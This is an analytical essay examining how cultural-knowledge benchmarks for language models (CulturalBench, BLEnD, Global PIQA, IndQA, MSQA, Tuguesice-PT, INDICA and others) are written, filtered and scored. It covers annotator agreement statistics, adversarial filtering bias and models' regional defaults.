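Multi-mode questions add little to the Hard version's overall difficulty because they make up only 8% of it. The overall average is about 47.2%, and leaving them out would raise it to 49.6%.

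### Where does the human score come from?

Chiu and colleagues compare the models with the same human baseline, 92.4%, for both versions. Several details suggest that this figure comes from the five annotators' votes rather than a separate test with new people.

The annotators' score is the same for both versions because the researchers used one set of responses for both. Annotators could tick as many options as they liked, which amounts to judging all four, so their responses fit either format. If new people had taken the two tests separately, identical scores would have been surprising, because the Hard version is much stricter.

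The figure also fell only slightly, from 92.6% to 92.4%, when the benchmark grew from 1,227 questions to 1,696. One would expect a change this small if the researchers recalculated the same statistic from a larger set of votes.

The agreement filter also limits what that statistic could be. Every surviving question has an option that at least four of the five annotators chose. If the baseline is the share of annotators who chose the correct option, it can't be lower than 80%, however little people in the country agree in general. Leaving aside the few multi-mode questions, a baseline of 92.4% would mean that the annotators were unanimous on 62% of the questions and had one dissenter on the other 38%:

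0.62 × 100% + 0.38 × 80% = 92.4%.

This doesn't prove how the researchers calculated the figure, but it would be unwise to treat it as the result of an independent human test. If it does come from these votes, the people being scored also set the answer key, and the questions were kept because they agreed on the answers. (IndoCulture's perfect human score is a more extreme case of this.) Five new people from the same country would probably score somewhat lower, because some questions must have reached four votes by luck.

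The problem is more serious for the Hard version. A Moroccan annotator asked how people greet acquaintances in the street might tick both "peace be upon you" and a hug, when the key accepts only the first. Under a simple measure of agreement, this annotator would count as right for ticking the correct option, but a model that made the same two choices would get no point in the Hard version. Unless the researchers also required annotators to leave every wrong option unticked, 92.4% is too high a standard for that version.

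On the Easy version, o1 was less than three points below the human figure, while on the Hard version the best model was about 31 points below it. The second gap is less reliable because the people may never have been subject to the rule that caused most of the models' lost points.

### What happens when people write questions to beat a model?

Writing questions against one model may put that model at a disadvantage. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues that if a model makes any errors, researchers can in principle build a test from only those errors, and the model will score zero. On this view, an absolute score on such a test does not measure ability.

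The objection applies less strongly to CulturalBench, because its writers did not have to produce questions that the model got wrong. In the pilot, GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 39.7% of the final 252 questions correctly, even though people had written them to make it fail. The full benchmark also contains some very easy questions, such as the one about the language of Japan. Still, a score depends partly on how long the writers kept revising, and nobody can say how many revisions would make the test representative of ordinary questions about a place.

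Comparisons between models may also be unfair. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and Huang, 2021) used an algorithm to remove easy examples from existing tests, with each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, the model that determines which examples count as easy. The ranking of the models could change considerably with the choice of adversary. In smaller experiments with questions that people had written to beat a model, the adversary's score dropped more than the other models' scores did.

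The pilot results are partly consistent with this. GPT-4 Turbo came first of the nine models with 72.2%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo came eighth, only two points ahead of the small model Mistral 7B. But the effect of the revisions suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly at least partly because it was a weak model. On questions from the group without hints, both models lost about 11 points over ten revisions, with GPT-3.5 Turbo falling from 48.9% to 37.5% and GPT-4 Turbo from 60.9% to 50.0%. Meta's Llama 70B lost more than either. Few writers are likely to have made ten revisions, so the later figures are rough, but they indicate that the writers found difficulties that many models shared.

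GPT-4 helped write the hints, so it might have an advantage on the questions it helped to shape. GPT-4 Turbo scored 71.7% on the questions written without AI help and 72.7% on those written with it. Claude 3 Opus, a model from a different company, also rose slightly, from 69.9% to 71.2%, which suggests that GPT-4 had no special advantage. Mistral Large fell from 62.8% to 52.5%. The AI-assisted questions seem to have been harder for middling models and no harder for the two strongest. With only 113 and 139 questions in the two groups, even Mistral Large's fall could be partly chance.

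Chiu and colleagues suggest using several models as adversaries, chosen at random and including stronger ones. This would spread any disadvantage more evenly across models, but it would not make the questions more typical of what people ask, since the writers would still be looking for questions that models get wrong.

Phang and colleagues also found that their filtering algorithm kept too many examples on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models came to depend on the most disputed answers. CulturalBench handles this problem better because the five local people vote after the writers have finished trying to beat the model. A question that the model got wrong only because its answer was debatable is likely to fail the vote. The vote is less effective against confusing wording, since five people can misread a double negative in the same way.

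## How else can local people write the questions, and which designs avoid clichés?

BLEnD's writers needed questions that suited every country, and CulturalBench's writers were looking for questions a model would get wrong. Other benchmarks give local people different instructions, and some let them write in their own language about whatever they think a local would know. The sharpest dispute is over tourist clichés, which one group of researchers blames partly on BLEnD's shared templates.

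### Who writes, and from what?

Many benchmarks pay outside annotators to write questions. *Global PIQA* offered co-authorship instead, because its organisers thought that paid writers had little reason to do the work well. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries took part, most of them language technology specialists who speak the language they wrote in.

Each example has a prompt and two solutions, only one of which is right. The prompt might be the goal of cooking a particular dish, and the solutions two ways to do it. The organisers asked for things that an average native speaker would probably know, and encouraged writers to use local foods, customs, folklore and everyday objects. They also wanted the two solutions to be as similar as possible, with no wrong answer "so absurd that it is extremely obvious".

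Beyond that, the groups could work as they liked. One spent a month adapting sentences that family and friends had said. Another read its examples aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural and true to life. Twenty-nine groups took ideas from recipe blogs, how-to books and similar sources. Of the 146 groups, 128 drafted everything without a language model. Two groups that tried a language model discarded about four-fifths of its drafts, and a group working on Azerbaijani rejected all the drafts it generated with one.

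After cleaning, the collection held about 29,100 examples, from which the organisers chose 100 for each of 136 language varieties. They took culturally specific examples first and, among those, preferred ones written without a model. In the final set, 59.9% of the examples are culturally specific, and 4.1% were written with a model's help. This selection strongly affected both figures, because examples that weren't culturally specific often dominated the full collection.

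The label "culturally specific" is also broad. An example qualifies if it describes a local tradition, if the right answer probably varies by region, or if it merely contains a word that translates badly into English, such as the name of a dish. A question about how to stop a local dumpling from sticking to the pot could qualify just because it names the dumpling, although cooks anywhere would know the answer. The share of examples that test local knowledge is therefore probably below 59.9%.

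OpenAI looked for distinguished writers instead. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions that 261 Indian experts wrote in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The experts include a Telugu actor with more than 750 films, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha. Their task was to write difficult questions that require reasoning, and everyday life is only one of ten subject areas, which also include architecture, law and literature. Expertise helps with a question about temple design, but a famous poet knows no more than other residents about how long guests stay at a wedding lunch.

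In a third set, *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers started from documents in the original language. They searched sources ranging from encyclopaedias and legal databases to regional forums and folklore sites for facts that belong to a particular culture, and turned these into 1,064 questions in 11 languages. Each question must have one short answer that does not change over time, and at least one authoritative source.

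This approach makes answers easy to verify, but it misses whatever nobody has documented. It also lets in facts that few local people know. One question is about how many times a gong sounds at a Murut Kolor funeral, and another about where and when the doctors of Tver, in Russia, opened their first congress. Only 186 of the questions are about social norms and customs, the category closest to everyday life. Using native sources did keep the set from mostly covering facts documented in English, since Chen and colleagues found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

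### Who checks, and against what?

*Global PIQA* relies on native speakers to reread the examples. In 92 of the 146 groups, more than one native speaker checked each example before submission. The contributors later reread the final set while correcting its English translations, and changed 7.3% of the examples in the original language, even though researchers named on the paper had written them. The people rereading were often the writers themselves or their colleagues, and no separate panel had to agree on the answers.

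MSQA's checks are more elaborate because there are documents to check against. A program retrieves evidence for the answer, and a language model looks for ambiguity. Quality inspectors then compare the question with its source and look for one or two more sources. Native speakers check that the question is appropriate and correct in its cultural setting, and a project lead gives final approval. The inspectors usually have a university degree. They can be non-native speakers if they hold an advanced language certificate.

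Errors can still get through. In a list of sample questions, the paper gives 1916 as the reference answer for the year Brazil became a kingdom united with Portugal, but the correct year is 1815. The mistake may be only in the paper, but if it is also in the dataset, a model that answers 1815 will be marked wrong.

For each question, IndQA's experts wrote an ideal reply and a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. A grading model decides which criteria a reply meets. For example, if the criteria were worth five, three and two points, a reply that met the first and last would earn 70%. This suits questions whose answers need explaining or have several parts, which BLEnD's word matching handles badly. But the score depends on one expert's view of a good answer, although other experts reviewed it, and on how well the grading model applies that view.

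Chen and colleagues tested their MSQA questions on three existing models. If the models answered a question correctly too often, a person reviewed it and could revise it, replace it or label it as easier. OpenAI kept a question only if most of its own strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) failed to give an acceptable answer. CulturalBench had no such requirement.

This selection distorts comparisons with other companies' models. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and both get 40 of the same questions right. If researchers keep only the 40 questions that the first model got wrong, it scores zero. The second model answers 20 of them correctly and scores 50%, although the two were equally good on the full set. OpenAI's filter has a milder effect, because it used several models and a failed answer can still earn some points, but it biases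 the comparison in the same direction. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter could put all of its models at a disadvantage.

The education site Adda247 lists the scores at launch: 34.9% for GPT-5, 34.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28.5% for xAI's Grok 4 and 28.1% for o3. On unfiltered questions, GPT-5's lead might have been larger, and o3 might have finished clearly ahead of Grok 4. Without scores on the discarded questions, nobody can tell how much the filtering lowered the OpenAI models' results. Newer models have overtaken all of these, but the selection still affects comparisons, since later OpenAI models may share some of the earlier ones' weaknesses.

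OpenAI plans to use IndQA to track progress within a family of models. The selection distorts this comparison too, because it artificially lowers the scores of the models used for filtering. GPT-4o, one of those models, scored 20.3%, so part of the rise to GPT-5's 34.9% may come from the filter. Some of the improvement is surely real, since the older GPT-4 Turbo wasn't used for filtering and scored only 12.1%.

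### Do shared templates invite clichés?

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to BLEnD's reuse of the same questions everywhere. One of their examples, "What do young people from Spain usually drink at the night club?", can only be answered with a generalisation. Linguists call such statements generics. People accept "Italians are good skiers", for example, even though many Italians don't ski. Residents will generalise differently, and Branco and colleagues expect their answers to favour stereotypes and things visitors find picturesque.

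BLEnD's data support the claim that annotators disagree better than the claim that they fall back on clichés. When asked about the most popular indoor sport in Spain, a question Branco and colleagues mention, two Spanish annotators named basketball, two named indoor football and one named seven-a-side football. None of these answers is a cliché about Spain. On street food, British annotators gave two votes each to kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips, while Spanish annotators gave two votes to churros and one each to chips and sunflower seeds. A tourist could have guessed the churros and the fish and chips, but probably not the kebabs or the sunflower seeds. These are only a few answers out of thousands, but they suggest that residents don't simply repeat the clichés about their country.

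The objection applies more to the scoring than to the annotators. Any listed answer counts as correct, so a model that has learned only the tourist's view of Britain can answer "fish and chips" and be marked right. A model could therefore score highly with a rather stereotyped picture of a place, even when the annotators' answers are varied.

Branco and colleagues also write that all but one of the earlier studies they review presented no guidelines for annotators. This is wrong about BLEnD, for which Myung and colleagues published instructions. These warn annotators against stereotypical topics. They also warn against factual questions, which Branco and colleagues require. The two groups disagree over whether a test of culture should ask about habits, which rarely have one correct answer, or about facts, which usually do.

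Their second objection is that templates apply one country's concerns to another. BLEnD's files include a question about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China, where people don't celebrate it. Such a question doesn't necessarily affect a score, because annotators can reply that it doesn't apply to their culture or that they don't know, and BLEnD's filters then remove some of these questions.

These safeguards work only if annotators use them, and someone who has heard of Thanksgiving may answer "turkey" instead. Even when they do use them, if the Thanksgiving question is dropped for China, no question about a Chinese festival replaces it, so China's score is based on fewer questions.

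Finally, Branco and colleagues object that BLEnD names the country in the question. People don't start a chatbot conversation by saying "in Spain", so the test gives the model help that it won't have in ordinary use. The general point is sound. A model may know how people celebrate in Lisbon and still describe celebrations in Rio de Janeiro unless the user mentions Portugal, and BLEnD can't detect this failure. Naming the country is natural, though, when a traveller asks about somewhere else. The example Branco and colleagues give is weak, because they ask what a nuclear family is and take the reply "two parents and their children" as a sign of poor alignment with Chinese culture, when this is what the term means.

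### A Portuguese test that doesn't mention Portugal

Branco and colleagues, at the universities of Lisbon and Beira Interior, wrote 15 rules for questions about Portuguese culture. Each question should be short and factual, with one correct answer that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal would know. The answer should rest on information at least three years old and be different in Brazil and other Portuguese-speaking countries. Writers must avoid stereotypes, proper names and any mention of Portugal. Ideally, ChatGPT and similar systems should get the question wrong. The rules leave it to the writers to decide what counts as Portuguese culture.

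The approved examples include which place is the capital of stone soup, how long the bus takes from the capital to the second-largest city, and who the first king was. The rejected examples include what people usually say about politics and which Portuguese city is the "Venice of Portugal".

These rules should keep out most tourist clichés, but they also keep out most habits. A writer who follows them can't ask when guests arrive at a party, because that question has no single correct answer. The writer can ask about the first king, but encyclopaedias cover that, and Branco and colleagues criticise other datasets for relying on encyclopaedic knowledge. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) describes less strict rules for questions about the Igbo of Nigeria. Writers had to avoid questions with several defensible answers, as well as superficial ones that test only recall. They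 also had to leave out gender stereotypes "unless culturally required", which gave them more freedom and more responsibility than BLEnD's advice to avoid such topics.

Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote questions under the Portuguese rules, and a separate team checked them and removed duplicates. The resulting set, Tuguesice-PT, has 327 questions. For comparison, the researchers machine-translated part of BLEnD into Portuguese, and the checking team revised the questions and supplied the answers. This set, BLEnD-PT, has 232 questions.

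The main experiment compares Meta's Llama models with the Gervásio models, which are Llama models that researchers at Lisbon, including Branco, trained further on Portuguese. If a test measures alignment with Portuguese culture, each Gervásio model should score higher than the Llama model it came from. Each model answered every question twice, once on its own and once after an instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

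| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question only | Tuguesice-PT, with instruction | BLEnD-PT, question only | BLEnD-PT, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
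| Sabiá 7B | 8.0 | 27.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |

Without the instruction, the larger Gervásio model beat its Llama counterpart by 14.1 percentage points on Tuguesice-PT but by only 1.7 on BLEnD-PT. Branco and colleagues conclude that their design better distinguishes specialised models from general ones. Almost all the evidence comes from that one pair of models, since the smaller Gervásio led by only 1.5 points (five questions) on Tuguesice-PT and 1.3 on BLEnD-PT.

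Gervásio's lead disappeared once the models were told that the questions were about Portugal. Both Llama models then scored slightly higher than the Gervásio models built from them. The extra training seems to have changed which country the models answer for by default, without adding much information about Portugal. For example, one approved question is about the year of the republican revolution. The answer is 1910 in Portugal, but Brazil became a republic in 1889 and has about 20 times as many people, so answering for Brazil is reasonable when the question doesn't name a country. Tuguesice-PT is useful because it detects such answers, which are wrong for a user in Lisbon, but they don't show that a model lacks information about Portugal.

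The instruction made little difference on BLEnD-PT, except for Sabiá, a model trained for Brazilian Portuguese. Branco and colleagues see this as a sign that BLEnD's design hides poor alignment. A simpler explanation is that BLEnD's questions already name the country, so the instruction mostly repeats them. Gemini's results also count against the claim that Tuguesice-PT is harder. With the country given, it answered 77.7% of questions correctly on Tuguesice-PT but only 54.7% on BLEnD-PT.

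BLEnD-PT also differs from BLEnD in how it collects and scores answers. In BLEnD, a model can match any of five residents' answers. In BLEnD-PT, the checking team supplied the answers, and the program appears to look for a single one. Asked what young people drink at a nightclub, a model could name a drink that is popular in Portugal and get no credit. This may be one reason why no model scored above 55.2%. That result fits the complaint that such questions have no single answer, but it is weak evidence of how the models would have scored with five Portuguese annotators.

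Tuguesice-PT separates strong models from weak ones more clearly than BLEnD-PT does. Even with the instruction, scores range over about 50 points, compared with 24 on BLEnD-PT. Its two prompts, one that gives the country and one that doesn't, are also worth adopting in other benchmarks. The score with the country given fairly measures what a model knows, and the drop without it shows how often the model fails to apply that knowledge to the user's country.

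### What does free writing cost?

Even if a Brazilian team wrote 327 questions under the same rules, comparing scores on the two sets wouldn't show whether a model knows Brazil better than Portugal, because one team might have written harder questions. Chen and colleagues found this problem in MSQA, where the Thai and Portuguese questions tend to be easier and the Japanese ones harder. OpenAI warns against using IndQA to rank languages for a similar reason. Tests from separate teams can differ even more. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) examines native test sets that include official school exams in Estonian and open questions about Swedish personalities and events. A higher score on one of these would be almost no evidence that a model knows that country better.

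*Global PIQA* adds a separate set of shared questions. Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions that were meant to involve no local customs. Gemini translated them into 131 language varieties, and native speakers corrected the results. Six questions had to be removed, including one that depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, which at least 25 of the varieties describe with the same verb. Two more were removed only in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language with no words for north, south, east and west. Questions about local customs would probably be even harder to translate.

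The remaining 103 questions, which are translated, allow direct comparisons of reasoning and language skills between languages, but don't test knowledge of customs. They are most useful alongside the freely written questions. In Lingala, the best score falls from 92% on the translated questions to 72% on the freely written ones, even though the latter are easier to guess because they have two options instead of four. Poor Lingala is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. The model may lack local knowledge, but the Lingala group may also have written unusually difficult examples, and the translated questions can't rule that out.

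Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) try to combine the two approaches in *Macaron*. They wrote 100 templates with gaps, and two local people in each of 20 countries filled the gaps with local content. In one template, the writer lists four gifts and the model has to say how many are suitable for a wedding in that country. Writers had to avoid tourist facts and obscure trivia, and skip templates that made no sense locally. They also drew the incorrect options from their own culture, so a model can't find the answer by eliminating everything foreign, as it often can in BLEnD's multiple-choice questions. Three other native speakers then answered every question, and on average all three chose the same option 90.9% of the time.

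This keeps the form of the question constant, but not its difficulty. One writer may list four gifts that any outsider could judge, while another includes an object that is unlucky only in that country. Some templates also test other skills. The wedding question is among the hardest, partly because the model has to judge all four gifts correctly and then count them. The easiest template asks which country a person with a certain surname probably comes from. The average score on it is 92.5%, and answering needs little more than an association between a name and a place.

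The choice between freely written and shared questions depends on what is being compared. A company choosing a model for users in Kyrgyzstan can use questions that Kyrgyz people wrote freely, because every model is tested on the same ones and it doesn't matter whether they are harder than the Italian set. Testing whether models serve Kyrgyz users worse than Italian users requires shared questions, some of which will suit Italy better.

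## What does agreement among five local people establish?

All of these benchmarks rely on the judgement of a few people per question. *Common to Whom?* introduced INDICA, a benchmark that applies CulturalBench's four-of-five rule within each region of India. Simple arithmetic shows that a sample of five can mislead, even when four people agree.

### The arithmetic of four out of five

Suppose each annotator endorses an answer with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The answer passes if exactly four people endorse it, which can happen in five ways, or if all five do:

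chance of passing = 5 × *p*⁴ × (1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Share of people who would endorse the answer | Chance of at least four votes | Chance of all five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 59% |
| 80% | 74% | 33% |
| 70% | 53% | 17% |
| 60% | 34% | 8% |
| 50% | 19% | 3% |

The rule keeps most customs that almost everyone recognises. However, an answer that 70% of people would endorse fails nearly half the time, and an answer that only half would endorse passes about one time in five. Requiring all five votes would exclude most of those contested answers, but it would also discard 41% of the answers that nine in ten people support.

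The number of contested answers in a benchmark depends on what the writers submit. If they submit 100 answers that 90% of the country supports, 100 that 70% supports and 100 that 50% supports, the rule keeps about 92, 53 and 19 of them. Roughly one in nine of the answers kept would have only 50% support. Nobody knows the real mix, and the votes on any one question are weak evidence of how many people support its answer. With four votes out of five, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true level of support runs from 28% to over 99%.

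The problem is worse when two answers compete. Suppose half the families in a country give children their presents on the eve of a holiday and half on the morning of the holiday, and each of the five annotators picks one. At least four will pick the same answer 37.5% of the time, in which case the question is kept and the answer key counts the other half's custom as wrong.

The table underestimates how easily some customs pass, because annotators report what people around them do, which may differ from what they do themselves. If 60% of a country follows a custom and everyone knows that it is the most common one, nearly all annotators may endorse it, and it will pass easily. So will a custom that survives mainly by reputation, such as a wedding costume that everyone can name but few couples still wear. Agreement is therefore better evidence that local people recognise an answer than that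 most of them follow the custom.

Chiu and colleagues also let annotators reply that they didn't know or that no option was right, so they didn't have to guess. But if one of the five doesn't know, the other four must all agree, and an answer with 90% support passes only 66% of the time. An answer can therefore fail because people dispute the custom or because some of them have never heard of it, and the result doesn't show which.

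### Who are the five people?

The formula also assumes that the five are a random draw from the country. Chiu and colleagues recruited theirs on Prolific, and their figures on age and occupation show how far from random the draw was. Among the North African annotators, 69% were aged 18 to 29, 53% were students and fewer than 1% were 50 or older. Half of the South Asian annotators were under 30, and 46% were students. In North America, only 27% were under 30 and 13% were students, while 19% were at least 50. (The same table lists 61% of the Northern European annotators as Asian, so some of its columns may be mislabelled.)

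The annotators' youth matters more for some questions than for others. One CulturalBench question is about what Vietnamese grandparents usually give their grandchildren at Lunar New Year. None of the Southeast Asian annotators was 60 or older, but a 25-year-old knows the answer from having received the money. The same person is a less reliable source on how a family arranges a funeral.

People with similar backgrounds can agree with each other and still be unrepresentative. Suppose 90% of young, well-connected people follow a custom, but only 50% of everyone else does. If the first group makes up a fifth of the population, 58% of the country follows the custom. The chance that at least four out of five people follow it is 30% if they are drawn at random from the whole country, but 92% if they are drawn from the young, well-connected group. Recruiting 50 people from that group instead of five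 would give a more precise estimate of the group's habits, but wouldn't make it a better estimate of the country's.

In some places the researchers had few annotators to choose from. Chiu and colleagues included a country or region only if Prolific had at least ten active annotators there, and it had fewer than 30 for places such as Bangladesh. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on how researchers collect and combine human labels, reports that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies can go online only by smartphone, so they can't do most annotation tasks.

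Workers may also agree because they fear losing their pay. According to Munir and colleagues, this fear may lead them to suppress their own view and guess what the requester wants. If five workers make the same guess, their answers look the same as if they shared a custom. Recruiting annotators directly avoids the platform but can narrow the sample in another way. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that BLEnD's five annotators sometimes came from the same locality.

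### Five regions and twenty-five people

INDICA tests whether a whole country is a sensible unit for such questions. The researchers started from the Outline of Cultural Materials, a catalogue anthropologists use to classify human practices, and chose eight areas of everyday life. GPT-4 proposed topics, and the researchers selected 39 of them. For each topic they wrote three to eight sample questions, and GPT-4 produced more in the same style. The researchers then removed ambiguous, repetitive and purely institutional questions, which left 611.

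GPT-4 was instructed to look for knowledge that at least 70% of a cultural group shares when it proposed topics. By the formula above, a four-of-five rule discards almost half of the answers that exactly 70% of the group shares.

The researchers then recruited five people each from North, South, East, West and Central India through Prolific. All 25 had spent most of their lives in their region, and each answered every question in their own words. The survey had 41 parts that took between 20 and 67 minutes each, or about 14 to 46 hours per person in total.

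GPT-4o first judged which answers meant the same thing, and two of the researchers checked every case. A region had a gold answer if at least four of its five people agreed. The final benchmark consists of the 515 questions that had a gold answer in at least one region. Across all 611 questions, 1,630 of the 3,055 question-region pairs (53%) had a gold answer. The formula gives the same rate when 70% of people support an answer, although the real questions must have varied widely around that level.

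The best-known result is that only 39.4% of questions drew the same answer in all five regions. This is 52 of the 132 questions on which every region had reached its own consensus. The abstract mentions 515 questions just before this figure, so a reader could easily take it as a share of those. An appendix gives different counts, 49 of 106, or 46%.

The smaller base is the right one because a region without four matching answers has no position to compare with the others, and small samples will often fail to produce one. Even if India had no regional differences, and 80% of people everywhere gave the same answer to each question, all five groups would reach four votes on only about 22% of the questions. The real share is also about 22% (132 of 611). Counting the other questions as regional differences would therefore treat sampling error as diversity.

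The result also depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. Of the 106 questions in the appendix, GPT-4o found agreement across all regions on 75, and the researchers overruled it on 26 of those. Their standard was strict enough to treat "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. It also separated "jewellery" in North India from "bangles" in South India as gifts to new parents, although bangles are jewellery. A looser but still defensible standard would put agreement across all regions between 46% and 71%.

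Other differences are clearly real. When asked about games at harvest festivals, people in South India named jallikattu, in which men try to hold on to a bull, while those in Central India named kite flying.

*Common to Whom?* concludes that everyday knowledge in India is mostly regional. That is fair if all five regions must agree, but this is a demanding test, and pairs of regions agree more often. On questions where each region had an agreed answer, South and East India, the least similar pair, gave the same answer 60% of the time, and North and Central India, the most similar, 68%. Nobody can tell whether these differences are large without the same comparison between India and a neighbouring country.

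The percentages vary a great deal between areas of life, as the next table shows. They are out of all 515 questions, including those on which at least one region had no consensus, so the figure to compare them with is 10.1%, not 39.4%.

| Area of life | Questions | Same answer in all five regions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 53 | 12 | 22.6% |
| Education | 58 | 8 | 13.8% |
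| Clothing and adornment | 59 | 8 | 13.6% |
| Communication | 47 | 6 | 12.8% |
| Relations between people | 86 | 9 | 10.5% |
| Finance | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Food | 50 | 3 | 6.0% |
| Festivals and rituals | 109 | 2 | 1.8% |
| All | 515 | 52 | 10.1% |

The order is plausible, since regions share a road network and national exams but not a festival calendar. Some of the agreement on traffic comes from the law rather than habit. For example, people from all five regions said that tinted car windows are not allowed. The figure for festivals may be very low because regions celebrate differently, or because people within a region do, perhaps according to their religion. The table can't separate these two explanations.

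East India reached a consensus on only 276 questions, compared with 354 in West India. *Common to Whom?* suggests that the East is more diverse. But one unusual or tired annotator could produce the same result, because the same five people answered every question. If one of them never matched the rest, an answer with 80% support would reach consensus 41% of the time instead of 74%.

The regions are also large. South India includes Kerala, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, Telangana and Andhra Pradesh, so five people can represent every state only if each comes from a different one. INDICA shows that a single answer for all of India is often wrong, but it has to treat each region as a single unit, just as the work it criticises treats the nation.

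### Which India do models describe?

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which newer models have since replaced. In the first test, the question named the region and the model answered freely. Depending on the model, 13.4% to 20.9% of replies were fully correct. Giving half a point for partly correct replies raised the scores to 49.5% to 52.6%.

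The low figures for fully correct replies are mostly a result of the marking. Gemini 3 Flash judged the replies, with instructions to give only half credit to any that added to the gold answer, even if the addition was true. The researchers examined 100 partly correct replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that extra material was the only fault in 89 of them. If that sample is typical, counting such replies as correct would raise the model's score for fully correct replies from 14% to about 81%. This is an upper limit, since some of the additions were probably false or described another region. Only 10.6% of the model's replies were plainly wrong.

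Accuracy differed by only three to five percentage points between regions, so the models seemed to know about as much about one part of India as another. A second test used 79 multiple-choice questions that didn't name a region. At least three regions had given different answers to each question, and each option represented one or more regions. A model with no regional preference would choose each region's answer about 20% of the time. All eight models chose answers from Central India (24.7% to 28.8%) and North India (22.4% to 26.1%) more often than that, and answers from West India (12.9% to 17.7%) and East India (13.3% to 18.9%) less often.

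*Common to Whom?* attributes this to the dominance of Hindi in Indian web text, the way models break up words in less common languages, and Bollywood. It doesn't test these explanations, though the first is plausible. As with the Portuguese questions that never mention Portugal, the models appear to have the local information but default to one region unless asked about another.

It is less clear whether this is an error. The test gives every region equal weight regardless of population, but a model asked only about "India" could reasonably describe what most Indians do. Regions also share some answers. In the paper's own example, a model that chooses jewellery as the gift for new parents counts as preferring North India, although people in Central India also named jewellery, along with sweets. The significance test treats 30 runs of each question as separate evidence, which overstates the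 certainty of the result. Still, all eight models lean in the same direction, and a user in Kolkata or Mumbai who asks about "our" customs would have some reason to complain about the answer.

### Should a benchmark keep disagreement?

In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) draw on anthropology to describe culture as something people enact and argue about, so researchers should record disagreement too. Dividing a country into regions still assumes that each region has a correct answer, and they reject that assumption. In their view, national borders are the product of politics and colonial history and hide differences of language, ethnicity and religion. A handful of annotators can't represent a population that also varies by class, gender and generation.

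Agreement among five people can exclude a minority's custom even when every annotator is careful and unprejudiced. Suppose a fifth of a country follows a different custom from the rest. Five people chosen at random will include nobody from that minority about a third of the time. If an answer needs four votes to pass, the majority's answer will pass 74% of the time and the minority's less than 1% of the time. The question therefore usually stays in the benchmark, and a model that describes the minority's custom is marked wrong.

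Munir and colleagues call majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination. Their review describes software that judges whether comments are toxic. When researchers changed the make-up of the panel whose judgements it was meant to reflect, 14% of the software's decisions changed.

Much of this evidence comes from judgements about offence and safety, and it applies only partly to customs. Someone who finds a remark insulting isn't wrong just because four others don't. But a good survey could find out which dish is most common at weddings in a country, and families who serve something else can accept the result. The objection is stronger when a question is worded as if everyone did the same thing, such as how people in a country greet their elders.

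AlKhamissi and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about which benchmarks they fault. They criticise six for assuming consensus, and these mainly test moral and social judgement. They leave out CulturalBench, although it discards every question without four matching votes. They also don't fault CulturalBench for using countries as cultures, although it pairs each question with a country or region. They do fault BLEnD for relying on national groups, but also credit it with progress for looking within nations as well as between them.

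BLEnD's answers provide a small test of whether grouping people by nation is useful. Myung and colleagues counted the words that each pair of places shared in their answers. Indonesia and its province of West Java shared the most, followed by the United States and the United Kingdom, and then Spain and Mexico. The first pair suggests that a nation can be a useful grouping, while the other two suggest that language and history can matter as much as borders. Some of the overlap between Indonesia and West Java may come from people in the national sample who are from the province.

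The practical reply to the anthropologists is that a benchmark needs something to mark against, because no model can be wrong if every answer is acceptable. Leaving out contested questions is reasonable as long as people read the score as a measure of knowledge of widely shared customs. But it also removes the questions best answered with "it depends", so a model that states one custom as if everybody followed it will rarely lose points for doing so.

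Accepting several answers recovers part of the variety. This works for snacks or street food, where any member of a group might choose any of the accepted answers, but less well when the right answer depends on who is involved. A visitor needs to know which greeting suits an older woman, but a model can score the point with any greeting on the list.

Researchers can also publish the votes with almost no extra work. Users can then set a stricter agreement threshold, or compare a model's scores on unanimous and divided questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues want more than this, including the annotators' reasons and a say for communities over which disputes matter. A three-to-two vote shows that people disagreed, and their reasons could show whether age, region or a misread question divided them. But with only five annotators, the reasons for the minority answer would come from just two people.

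### What happens to the minority answers?

The benchmarks differ in how much of the disagreement they preserve.

| Benchmark | Support an answer needs | What happens to the other answers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, short answers | one of five people | they all count as correct, and the data include the votes |
| BLEnD, multiple choice | the most votes, and at least two | they are not correct, but cannot serve as wrong options |
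| CulturalBench | four of five | they count as false, even with three votes |
| INDICA | four of five within a region | the region has no gold answer if none reaches four |
| ScopeBench | two of three, for a label | the norm is dropped if its label fails |

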